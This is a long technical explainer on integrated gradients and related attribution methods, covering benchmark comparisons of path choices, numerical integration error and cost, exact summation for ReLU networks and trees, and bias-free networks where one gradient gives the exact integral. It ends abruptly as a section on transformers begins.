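In practice, one has to sample the orders, and with a finite sample, completeness, sensitivity(a) and symmetry preservation hold only on average. In their main tests, Schut and colleagues use eight groups and 1,024 random orders, which takes 8,192 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 256 for their version of integrated gradients. From their timings, this comes to nearly four minutes per photograph on ResNet-50. Sampling the Shapley value directly is far slower, taking almost twelve minutes for a single order.

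All the methods in the table give zero to a feature that the network ignores, but they differ on three other axioms.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | Yes, from the blurred copy | Yes | No |
| Spectral IG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided IG | Yes | No | Yes, if ties move together |
| Manifold IG | Yes, between decoded pictures | Yes | No |
| FRInGe | Only for the endpoint it reaches | No | No |
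| Integrated decision gradients | No | No | Yes |
| IDGI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Path-sampled IG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The 2026 comparisons

Most of the comparisons use deletion and insertion tests. Deletion replaces pixels in order of attribution and averages the network's score along the way, so a lower average is better. Insertion restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

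Kim and colleagues compared Spectral IG with nine other methods on ImageNet and on sets of pet and flower photographs, using three classifiers for each. Spectral IG had the best DiffID in seven of the nine cases. Both exceptions were on ResNet18. Blur IG scored higher on pets (0.546 against 0.521), and on flowers so did both Blur IG and SAMP, which searches for paths that concentrate the credit on a few pixels. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral IG scored 0.342 and the straight line scored 0.159. Spectral IG took only 16% longer, 1.21 seconds per image instead of 1.05.

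But most of the methods started from a black image, while Blur IG started from a blurred one, so the comparison mixes the effect of the path with the effect of the baseline. A second test on 500 ImageNet photographs, again with ResNet18, varied the baseline for three methods.

| DiffID by baseline | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
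| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a blurred copy as the baseline, the straight line scores almost twice as high as with the zero image, and Spectral IG's lead shrinks from 0.189 to 0.010. Blur IG's advantage in the main comparison, where it scored 0.312, therefore probably comes more from the blurred baseline than from the path. Spectral IG still has the highest score in the table and depends least on the baseline, which is useful when no good baseline is available.

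The choice of output to attribute matters as much as the path. When Kim and colleagues attributed the logit instead of the probability, Spectral IG's DiffID fell by an average of 0.129, slightly more than its average lead over the straight line. Moving from coarse to fine is also not enough by itself. A path that adds spatial frequencies from low to high averaged 0.273, below the straight line's 0.288. On text, where word embeddings have no coarse and fine structure, Spectral IG did worse than the straight line in three of four cases.

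Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe against ten methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe came first on five of the six in a version of insertion that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in score. Blur IG did best on ordinary insertion and deletion. On Inception-v3, for example, it scored 0.758 on insertion, against 0.709 for FRInGe and 0.647 for integrated gradients. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the test favours Blur IG because the test replaces pixels with blurred ones. That is plausible, but the test on which FRInGe came first also uses a blurred picture, and FRInGe favours smooth pictures.

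Their experiments suggest that most of FRInGe's advantage comes from the smoothing. Without it, FRInGe's score on the test where it usually scores best drops from 0.597 to 0.399 on ResNet-18, below the 0.443 of integrated gradients. It also does slightly worse on all six networks than a simpler version that follows the same route without the geometry. They tuned each version separately, partly on the images they used for testing. FRInGe is also slow. It took between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps, and more than five minutes per image on ResNet-152.

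In the tests by Schut and colleagues, their method had the lowest deletion score on all three networks. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.014, against 0.060 for integrated gradients and 0.033 for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. But the deletion test uses images that combine parts of the photograph with parts of a baseline, and their method computes its gradients on similar images. When the test used a different baseline from the attribution, their method beat integrated gradients in only 12 of 20 combinations. With a black baseline for the attribution and a white one for the test, it scored 0.183, against 0.080 for integrated gradients.

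Studies comparing Guided IG with the straight line disagree. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that Guided IG did better on ResNets, as did Martino and Tschiatschek. Schut and colleagues found that the version described in the 2021 paper did worse on ResNet-50, scoring 0.102 against the straight line's 0.060 (lower is better), while the version in its developers' library did better, at 0.044. The library version changes up to a quarter of the pixels at each step instead of a tenth and limits the step size differently, so implementation details can reverse the result.

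The methods designed to keep the path near the data have improved little on the straight line. Kim and colleagues found that Enhanced IG and Manifold IG did slightly worse than the straight line on pets with all three classifiers, and about the same on ImageNet. Martino and Tschiatschek also found little difference between Manifold IG and the straight line on Inception-v3 and ResNet-18. The method of Schut and colleagues did well even though its intermediate patchworks look less like photographs than dimmed photographs do. This is some evidence that unrealistic intermediate pictures are not the main problem. However, all these results for the autoencoder methods come from researchers promoting a rival method, and a better autoencoder might help more.

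## Why does one image need many gradient evaluations, and how far can the number be cut?

Gradient × input takes one gradient evaluation per image, whereas the 2026 comparisons of paths gave integrated gradients 256 or 300.

Nearly all of this computation goes into dividing the total, F(x) − F(x′), among the pixels, since the total takes only two forward passes to compute. A single pixel's share can't generally be found by subtracting two network outputs, because its integrand is generally not the derivative of anything the network computes.

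A single unit does have a formula, because its slopes for the different features stay in the ratio of their weights all along the line. In a deep network, the ratios change along the way. ReLUs open and shut as the photograph brightens, and each switch changes the derivatives of the pixels that feed into that ReLU. A formula would have to include the location of every switch. With smooth nonlinearities such as softmax, there is generally no formula at all. (Networks without bias terms are an exception if the baseline is zero.)

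### The sum that replaces the integral

Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

This is the right-endpoint rule. It divides the line into m equal intervals and uses the gradient at the far end of each, so the last point is the photograph itself and the baseline is left out. In pseudocode:

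```
integrated_gradients(F, x, baseline, m, batch_size):
    total = 0                          # one running sum per feature
    split k = 1, 2, ..., m into batches of batch_size
    for each batch:
        points = baseline + (k/m) * (x - baseline), for every k in the batch
        total = total + sum of the gradients of F at these points
    attribution = (x - baseline) * total / m      # feature by feature
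    gap = sum(attribution) - (F(x) - F(baseline))
    return attribution, gap
```

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in the network's output from baseline to input. Exact integration would make it zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap and increasing the number of steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system because that network is highly nonlinear. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) found that the attributions converged after about 128 steps.

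### Counting the cost

The number of gradient evaluations for one input is

steps × baselines × outputs explained

With 128 steps, one baseline and one class per image, attributing the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set takes 6.4 million gradient evaluations. Training takes one gradient evaluation per image in each pass, so this is about as much computation as five passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Anyone who could train the network has enough compute for this. Using 32 baselines raises the computation to the equivalent of 160 passes. Explaining all 1,000 classes from a single baseline would take the equivalent of 5,000 passes, or somewhat less in practice, because the classes can share their forward passes.

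Averaging over many baselines doesn't require a full set of steps for each one, because expected gradients can draw both the baseline and the point on the path at random for every gradient. This introduces random error. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, notes that the variance of such an average is inversely proportional to the number of baselines, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Along the path itself, evenly spaced points are more accurate than random ones. For smooth models, Kamalov and colleagues give an error proportional to 1/m for m evenly spaced points, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

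Hentschel's own method needs fewer baselines because it chooses ones that are more alike. It weights real inputs by how close their predictions are to a neutral prediction, such as the average outcome. In Hentschel's examples, the attributions varied less between these baselines than between baselines drawn from the whole dataset. But this choice also changes what the attributions mean, because they now explain why a prediction differs from the neutral one.

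Evaluating gradients in batches saves time but doesn't reduce the number of evaluations. The m points on a straight line are known in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. A batch of 128 points needs about as much memory as a training batch of 128 images. If only 32 fit in memory, the computation takes four rounds. Guided IG can't batch its steps, because each gradient determines the next point.

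Computation time rarely matters for one photograph, but it matters a great deal when attributions are part of training, for example to penalise a network for relying on the background, because every training step needs new ones. Hesse and colleagues cite a study by Liu and Avci in which integrated gradients made training thirty times slower. They also timed the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On a single graphics processor, training with expected gradients and 32 baselines per image took about 130 times as long as training with an attribution that needs one gradient. This ratio is well above 32, so the number of gradient evaluations is only a rough guide to running time.

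### Where the error comes from

Let g(α) be the slope for one feature at position α on the path. The right-endpoint rule treats g as constant on each interval of width 1/m and equal to its value at the right end. If g rises at a rate g′, this value is too high by g′/(2m) on average over the interval. Averaged over all the intervals, the error is about

(g(1) − g(0)) / (2m)

so ten times as many steps make it ten times smaller. If the network saturates, the slope is often steeper at the baseline than at the input, and the attribution then comes out too small.

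The midpoint rule uses the gradient at the middle of each interval, with (k − ½)/m in place of k/m. If g is rising, the midpoint value is too high for the left half of the interval and too low for the right half, and the two errors cancel. Only the curvature of g is left, and it makes the result too low by about

(g′(1) − g′(0)) / (24m²)

so ten times as many steps make the error a hundred times smaller. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, also has an error proportional to 1/m² and needs one more gradient, at the baseline.

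In the earlier example F = x₁²x₂, the average slope for x₁ was 4. With ten steps, the right-endpoint rule gives 4.62 and the midpoint rule gives 3.99. The formulas predict errors of 0.6 and 0.01, close to the actual errors of 0.62 and 0.01.

In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches and then jumps, so the slope g isn't smooth. Suppose g jumps by J somewhere inside an interval. The right-endpoint rule applies the new slope to the whole interval, so it can be wrong by up to J/m. The midpoint rule uses the slope at the midpoint and can be wrong by up to J/(2m). Both limits are proportional to 1/m, so a jump removes the midpoint rule's main advantage.

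The gradient of the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) jumps once, at x = 1. The table compares the rules with m = 10. Gauss–Legendre, in the last row, is a standard rule that uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights.

| Rule | Share of x₁ in x₁²x₂ | f at x = 2 | f at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Right endpoint | 9.24 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Midpoint | 7.98 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
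| Trapezoidal | 8.04 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 8.00 | 1.0 | 1.06 |

At x = 2, the slope is 1 at only four of the right-endpoint rule's ten points, because the fifth lands on the kink, where software sets the slope to 0. Multiplying 4/10 by the distance of 2 gives 0.8. The midpoint rule has five points with slope 1 and gives exactly 1.0, but only because the kink, halfway along the path, happens to fall on a boundary between two intervals. With eleven steps, the middle point lands on the kink and the midpoint rule gives 0.91. With ten steps and the input at 3, the kink is a third of the way along the path, and the midpoint rule does no better than the right-endpoint rule.

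### A small gap can hide large errors

The completeness gap is one number, but there are as many attributions as features, so errors in different features can cancel. Let

F = x₁ − x₁²/2 + x₂²/2

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, and each feature's exact share is ½. Along the straight line, the slopes are 1 − α for x₁ and α for x₂, which add up to 1 at every point. A single step, with the gradient taken at the input, gives attributions of (0, 1). The completeness gap is zero, although x₁ has lost its whole share to x₂. Ten steps give (0.45, 0.55), and the gap is still zero.

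This happens on real networks too. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur computed integrated gradients exactly for ReLU networks, so they could measure the error of the usual sum. They tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR10's small photographs, with a black baseline. They first used enough steps to pass the check on the attributions' total, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and compared the result with the exact values. They then counted how many gradients each rule needed to come within 5% of those values.

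| Network | Error when the total passes | Left endpoint, 5% error | Right endpoint, 5% error | Trapezoidal, 5% error | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Big | 45% | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

An error of 24% to 45% is large for attributions that had passed the recommended check. Sundararajan and colleagues do not say whether their 5% applies to the total or to each share, but the check they recommend covers only the total. Anyone who picked m that way may have had much less accurate attributions than they thought. The evidence comes from three fairly small networks, so the size of the error may differ for ImageNet classifiers. The average step counts for 5% error are also slightly too low, because Sotoudeh and Thakur left out the images that needed more than 1,000 steps.

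The gap is still worth computing because a large one proves that the attributions are wrong. A better test of accuracy is to double m and check whether the attributions change. In the example above, going from one step to two changes them from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), so one step was not enough.

### Choosing the points better

The easiest improvement is to replace the one-sided endpoint rules with the trapezoidal or midpoint rule. In the CIFAR10 tests, the trapezoidal rule needed about a third fewer gradients than the endpoint rules on the small network, slightly more than a third fewer on the medium one, and 17% fewer on the big one. The reduction should have been much larger if the gradient had been smooth, because the trapezoidal error would then fall as 1/m². The jumps in the gradient probably explain the difference. The midpoint rule should do about as well as the trapezoidal rule, and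 it only requires changing k/m to (k − ½)/m in the pseudocode.

Gauss–Legendre points are the best choice for smooth functions. With m points, the rule is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. For x₁²x₂, two points, at α = 0.211 and α = 0.789, give the exact shares of 8 and 4, while the right-endpoint rule is off by about 15% even with ten points. But the Gauss–Legendre rule is accurate only when g is close to a polynomial, which it isn't if it has a jump. For the saturated function at x = 3, ten Gauss–Legendre points leave an error of 6%. The rule is more promising for networks with smooth activation functions, which many language models have, although a smooth function that turns sharply between two points causes the same problem as a kink.

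Uneven steps can reduce the number of evaluations further if the gradient is concentrated in one part of the path. In the 2016 tests on GoogLeNet, most photographs reached nearly their full score by α = 0.2. For these photographs, 80 of 100 evenly spaced points fall where the score barely changes. Putting 20 points in the first fifth of the path and five in the rest keeps the same spacing where the score rises, but needs 25 evaluations instead of 100. This fourfold reduction is calculated from an idealised curve and is not a measured speed-up. Each gradient also has to be multiplied by the width of its interval. Otherwise, the early part of the path would get extra weight, and the attributions would no longer add up to the right total.

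To decide where to place the points, a developer can first run forward passes along the line, which take less computation than gradient evaluations, and see where the score changes. An adaptive method can also compute a completeness gap for each interval, which is the difference between the interval's total attribution and the change in score across it, and then split the intervals with the largest gaps. Both approaches rely only on the score, which can stay flat while individual pixels have nonzero gradients, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the example with F = x₁ − x₁²/2 + x₂²/2, the gap is zero on every interval, so an adaptive method would never split any of them. Adaptive steps also add waiting time, because each round has to finish before the next can start.

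Early stopping starts with a few steps and doubles m until the attributions are good enough. The right-endpoint rule can reuse all its earlier points, because the points for m steps are also among the points for 2m. The midpoint rule can reuse its points when m triples, but not when it doubles. Images differ a lot in how many steps they need, so it is sensible to stop separately for each one. But using the completeness gap as the stopping rule leads to errors of 24% to 45% in the CIFAR10 results. Stopping when the attributions change by less than some tolerance is safer, but requires at least one extra doubling.

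### Adding up the pieces exactly

A ReLU network is linear along the path between the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so its gradient is constant on each linear piece. Multiplying one gradient per piece by the length of that piece and summing the results gives the exact integral, but finding the pieces is difficult.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a score for approving a loan and an extra premium. The score is

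ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3)

and the premium comes from another ReLU. Someone aged 20 earns $30,000 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30. Along the straight line between these two points, the number inside the score's ReLU rises steadily from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The number inside the premium's ReLU falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two-thirds of the way along. The line therefore has three pieces.

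The score's gradient is zero on the first piece and (−1.7, 1) on the other two. Age changes by 10 and income by 20, so integrated gradients assigns 10 × (−1.7) × ⅔ ≈ −11.3 to age and 20 × 1 × ⅔ ≈ 13.3 to income. These add up to 2, the whole change in the score. The right-endpoint rule with ten steps gives −11.9 and 14, which add up to 2.1.

For a deeper network, the method works through the layers in order. Within each piece found so far, the input to the next layer also moves in a straight line, so the same calculation shows where that layer's ReLUs switch. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows as dˡ for l ReLU layers of d units each. In practice, most ReLUs never switch along the line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that finding the pieces often takes only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units.

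However, the exact sum needed 19 to 52 times as many gradients as the left-endpoint rule needed for 5% error. On the small network, the path crossed about 28 linear pieces for every gradient the trapezoidal rule used, yet the rule still came within 5%. Most of the jumps in the gradient between pieces must therefore be small or cancel out. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact method where it is feasible, and otherwise suggest using it to work out how many samples an approximation needs. The method applies to logits but not to probabilities, because the softmax makes the gradient vary within each piece. It also doesn't apply to networks with smooth activation functions, which have no linear pieces.

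Exact summation reduces computation for models built from decision trees, where sampling gradients hardly works. A tree's prediction is constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) finds each threshold that the straight line crosses and assigns the jump in the prediction to the feature that crossed it. If several features cross at once, there is no obvious way to divide the jump, much as with max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal.

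Hentschel compared this with the usual sum, using small finite differences in place of gradients. On a tree with five splits and a true total of 1, the usual sum gave 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with both 20 and 100, and 1.008 with 1,000. On a larger model that predicts house prices, the exact sum had no completeness gap, while the usual sum's median gap was 100% of the total with 20 points, 445% with 200 and 86% with 1,000.

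The size of the speed-up is unclear. Hentschel reports that the usual sum with 1,000 points took roughly 2,700 times as long as exact summation, but the times in the paper's table are 2,764 seconds and 0.0082 seconds, a ratio of about 340,000. The longer time was also for only 100 houses, while the shorter one was for all 2,930. The comparison is with a method that is unsuitable for trees, and it doesn't show how much time exact summation could save on a neural network.

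Hentschel also describes a version that treats the model as a black box. It evaluates the prediction at points along the line, looks for jumps, and then moves one feature at a time across each jump to see which one caused it. The jumps between neighbouring points always add up to the right total, so the attributions do too, however few points the method uses. A completeness check would therefore pass even if the points were too far apart to separate two features' jumps.

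### Attribution to hidden units

The same integral can attribute the output to units inside the network. If hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j, its share is

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

as the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. This is conductance. If the output depends on the input only through one layer, the chain rule makes the shares of that layer's units add up to F(x) − F(x′).

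Conductance needs hardly any extra computation. The backward pass already computes ∂F/∂hⱼ for every unit on its way to the input, and the change in each activation from one point to the next replaces dhⱼ/dα. So m gradient evaluations give the conductance of every unit in the network. Finding how much each pixel contributed through each unit takes much more computation because it needs a separate backward pass for every unit.

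Layers near the output are also easier to integrate over, since fewer nonlinear functions remain above them. The saturated function has a single hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x), and outputs 1 − h. As x goes from 0 to 2, h falls from 1 to 0. The derivative of the output with respect to h is always −1, so the unit's share is (−1) × (0 − 1) = 1. One step gives this exactly, while the right-endpoint rule over the input gave 0.8 with ten steps. In any network where the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, the shares of that layer's units need no integration. This fits Cui and Fan's finding that integrated gradients had a much smaller completeness gap on a later layer than on an earlier one.

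Language-model researchers use path integrals to look for circuits, small sets of attention heads and other components that together carry out a task. They treat the network as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of another, and try to find which edges matter. Testing the edges one by one takes a forward pass for each, and there can be tens of thousands. Integrated gradients can score them all together. Each edge's score is the difference between its signal on the actual prompt and on a baseline prompt, multiplied by the average gradient at the receiving component. Each backward pass gives the gradients for all the components, so the method needs m gradient evaluations however many edges there are.

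People often use only a few steps to score edges. That can be reasonable when the aim is to rank the edges and discard the weakest, since a ranking can be right even if the scores are off by 20%. It is riskier for edges near the cut-off, and comparing the rankings at m and 2m steps would show how many of those edges cross it.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply integrated gradients within each layer of BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They measure how much each token contributes to each head's output, then how much each head contributes to the layer's output. They typically use 32 steps. Because a head's output is a vector, they reduce it to one number, its distance from the output at the baseline. This distance is zero at the baseline and has no gradient there, but the right-endpoint rule never evaluates the gradient at that point.

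Even with short paths through small parts of a network, the method needs many gradient evaluations because there are so many outputs to explain. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a 30-token sentence requires 4,320 integrals for the attention heads alone, one for each head at each output position. With 32 steps per integral, that makes 138,240 gradient evaluations. Each evaluation passes through only part of a layer, but Suzuki and colleagues still give the amount of computation as their reason for testing only BERT-base.

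The choice of baseline can double the computation. One baseline replaces every token with the token at the output position, so the token at that position gets an attribution of zero. One method estimates the missing share by computing the integrals again from a zero baseline.

Their main test checks whether multiplying the contributions through the heads gives the same result as attributing the whole layer directly. The smallest average distance between the two sets of attributions was 0.214. This doesn't show whether 32 steps were enough, because the two sets could agree and still share the same integration error.

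## For which networks does a single backward pass give the exact integral?

Integrated gradients needs many gradient evaluations because the slopes change along the path. If they all changed by a known factor, one gradient would be enough to work out the rest. Hesse and colleagues proved that this happens, for a baseline of zero, whenever the network is positively homogeneous, which means that

F(αx) = αᵏ F(x) for every α > 0

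for some fixed degree k of at least 1. If k = 1, doubling every input doubles the output. If k = 2, it quadruples the output.

### One gradient in place of the integral

Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes α · ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx), and the right side becomes αᵏ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x). Dividing by α gives

∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

The points αx, with α between 0 and 1, are the straight line from the zero baseline to x. So the gradient at the input determines the gradient everywhere on the line, and the integral is easy:

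IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

This is gradient × input divided by k. The earlier example F = x₁²x₂ has degree 3. At (2, 3), gradient × input gives (24, 12), and dividing by 3 gives (8, 4), the same shares that integration gives.

When k = 1, the two methods are identical. Consider a small ReLU network without biases,

F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (3, 1). The two units receive 4 and 2, so the output is 2. Both ReLUs are on, the gradient is (0, 2), and gradient × input gives (0, 2). On the line (3α, α), the units receive 4α and 2α. Both stay on all the way, so the gradient never changes and integrated gradients also gives (0, 2).

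Adding a bias of −1 to the second unit makes it ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and raises the output at (3, 1) to 3. The gradient there is still (0, 2), so gradient × input still gives (0, 2), which sums to 1 less than the total. Along the line, the second unit now receives 2α − 1, so it is off for the first half. The gradient is (1, 1) in that half and (0, 2) in the other, which averages to (½, 1½). Integrated gradients therefore gives (1½, 1½), so x₁ receives half the total, whereas it received nothing without the bias.

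The missing 1 is the bias times its own derivative, (−1) × (−1). FullGrad, a method by Srinivas and Fleuret, includes such bias terms alongside gradient × input, and together they sum to the output. In effect, it treats the biases as extra inputs, and a ReLU network is homogeneous in its inputs and biases jointly. But the path then starts from a network whose biases are also zero, so the comparison differs from the one in integrated gradients. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the practical version of FullGrad also drops some bias terms, so its total is no longer exact.

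### Why removing the biases is enough

Weighted sums, including convolution and average pooling, preserve a common positive factor α. A ReLU preserves it because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and max pooling preserves it because the largest value stays the largest. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and both carry the factor α. Biases are the only part of such a network that doesn't scale with the input. Without them, multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α, so k = 1.

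Scaling a photograph toward zero never switches a ReLU on or off in a bias-free network. The network is therefore linear along the line from zero to the photograph, and one gradient gives the exact integral, whereas the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur studied needed thousands of gradients per image.

Batch normalisation, which standard image networks use to keep the numbers in each layer in a stable range, contains a hidden bias because it subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned constant. Hesse and colleagues avoided this in their ResNet-50 by using a variant that trains without normalisation.

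The result applies to logits but not to probabilities. If two logits are 4 and 2, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. At a tenth of the contrast, the logits are 0.4 and 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.55. But the classes keep their ranking, so the predicted label doesn't change. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this by lowering the contrast of the ImageNet validation images. The accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, dropped sharply, while the accuracy of the bias-free version stayed the same.

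The logits of a bias-free network rise in proportion to α, so the network can't saturate along this line as GoogLeNet did. Because the theorem covers only bias-free networks, it doesn't offer a quick way to explain GoogLeNet or any other existing network with biases. Using it would mean training a different network without biases, and the attributions would explain the new network, not the original.

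Integrated gradients still has its faults in networks without biases. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has no bias, yet the credit jumps from x₁ to x₂ as x₁ rises past x₂.

### What removing the biases did on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They then measured the difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients with 128 steps as a percentage of each feature's integrated gradients attribution, and averaged it over features and images.

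| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference from IG without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

(Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes.)

The last column confirms the theorem, and the remaining difference is numerical integration error. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite earlier work for the claim that integrated gradients behaves like gradient × input on deep ReLU networks. This is exactly true without biases, but the second-to-last column shows that the two methods gave very different attributions on these three networks with biases. However, the measure weights a pixel with a tiny share as heavily as an important one, so the percentages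 may overstate the difference in the most visible parts of the heatmaps.

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is true for AlexNet and VGG16, but ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth. ResNet-50 was also the most accurate of the three, which is a reason to be cautious about stronger networks. Biases can matter a lot in a network trained with them. The 2024 review describes one that still classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 images correctly using only its bias terms. A network trained without biases can presumably compensate in other ways.

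Hesse and colleagues also ran masking tests on the bias-free AlexNet, replacing pixels with blurred ones in order of attribution. The first two scores in the table measure how well a method finds the pixels that raise or lower the logit. The other two measure accuracy when the test keeps the pixels with the largest absolute attributions or removes them first.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep largest (higher is better) | Remove largest (lower is better) |
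|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Gradient alone | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

The first two rows match because both methods compute the same numbers. Using a single backward pass reduces the computation 128-fold, but the match isn't separate evidence that the attributions are good. The comparison also omits gradient × input on the ordinary AlexNet, so it doesn't show how much the biases harm that method in practice.

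### Attribution priors

The saving matters most during training. An attribution prior is a penalty for attributions that the developer doesn't want, and the network learns by minimising

task loss + λ · penalty(attributions)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Besides computing new attributions, every training step has to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through the attribution calculation itself.

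Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, corrected a classifier of toxic comments by penalising the squared integrated gradients attribution of words for identity groups. The toxicity score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and the score for "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. Accuracy on Wikipedia comments went from 95.5% to 95.8%. Training took one minute without the penalty, 6 minutes with ten steps per attribution, and 30 minutes with 50 steps.

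Half an hour is manageable, but the same thirtyfold ratio is prohibitive for a large network. Hesse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at about 40 minutes per pass through ImageNet, or just under three days for 100 passes. At thirty times that, training would take almost twelve weeks.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which introduced expected gradients, points out that the method is an average and is therefore well suited to estimation from small batches. Each training step can use a rough estimate because the errors partly cancel over many steps, as they do in ordinary training on batches, but this leaves open how rough the estimate can be.

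Hesse and colleagues tested this on a medical survey, with a small network that predicts from 118 attributes whether a person will be alive ten years later. They used a prior that favours networks relying on few attributes, and trained on 200 random samples of 100 people each. When each method was limited to one gradient per attribution, the bias-free network with gradient × input predicted best. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples per attribution to match it, and did slightly better with more, perhaps because it allows biases and varied baselines.

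On ResNet-50, an iteration with 32 samples of expected gradients took 1.12 seconds and 14.6 GB of memory, while one with gradient × input took 0.0086 seconds and 4.2 GB. The 130-fold figure is the ratio of these two times. The sample count came from the survey and the timing from ImageNet, and nobody showed that ResNet-50 needs 32 samples. The batches also held only two images, so the ratio might differ at a normal batch size.

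Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used the bias-free ResNet-50 to reduce the computation needed for integrated gradients. They fine-tuned networks to keep positive attributions inside boxes that people had drawn around objects. Guided at the input layer, the best bias-free network on the PASCAL VOC photographs had 62.3% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, and the best ordinary network, guided with gradient × input, had 55.8%. Their F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, were almost equal, at 68.9% and 69.0%. A B-cos network did better on both measures, with 71.7% inside the boxes and an F1 score of 79.4%. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix that itself depends on the input, so each pixel's contribution can be read off directly. B-cos networks are therefore also worth considering for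 anyone willing to change the architecture to improve attributions.

Rao and colleagues also saved time in ways that don't depend on homogeneity. They penalised the attributions for only one randomly chosen class per image. For B-cos networks, they found that guiding a middle layer improved the input attributions about as much as guiding the input itself, and made training 1.7 times as fast.

### What a bias-free network cannot do

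A network without biases outputs zero when its input is zero. For a classifier, this means equal probabilities for all classes, which is reasonable for a blank image. It is less reasonable for a network that predicts house prices from features measured as differences from the average house, because the network would have to price the average house at zero. Measuring prices as differences from the average price would fix this, but doubling all of a house's feature differences would still have to double its predicted price difference.

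More generally, a bias-free network can compare its inputs with one another but not with a fixed number. For example, it can't compute ReLU(x − 10) from x alone. Adding a constant input of 1 would make this possible, but the constant would then vary along the path and receive its own attribution, as the biases do in FullGrad.

The baseline is fixed at zero, so it has the drawbacks of any single baseline. A developer could build in a different baseline x′ by subtracting x′ from the input before the first layer. The formula then holds for x′, but changing x′ later means retraining. Averaging over many baselines still requires computing the integral. Hesse and colleagues advise checking first whether a given network works without biases, because their results on three ImageNet networks and one small medical network may not hold for others.

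### Transformers

Removing biases doesn't make a transformer homogeneous. Transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image models, represent each word piece or image patch as a vector. An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of "value" vectors from all positions, and gets the weights by applying softmax to similarity scores.

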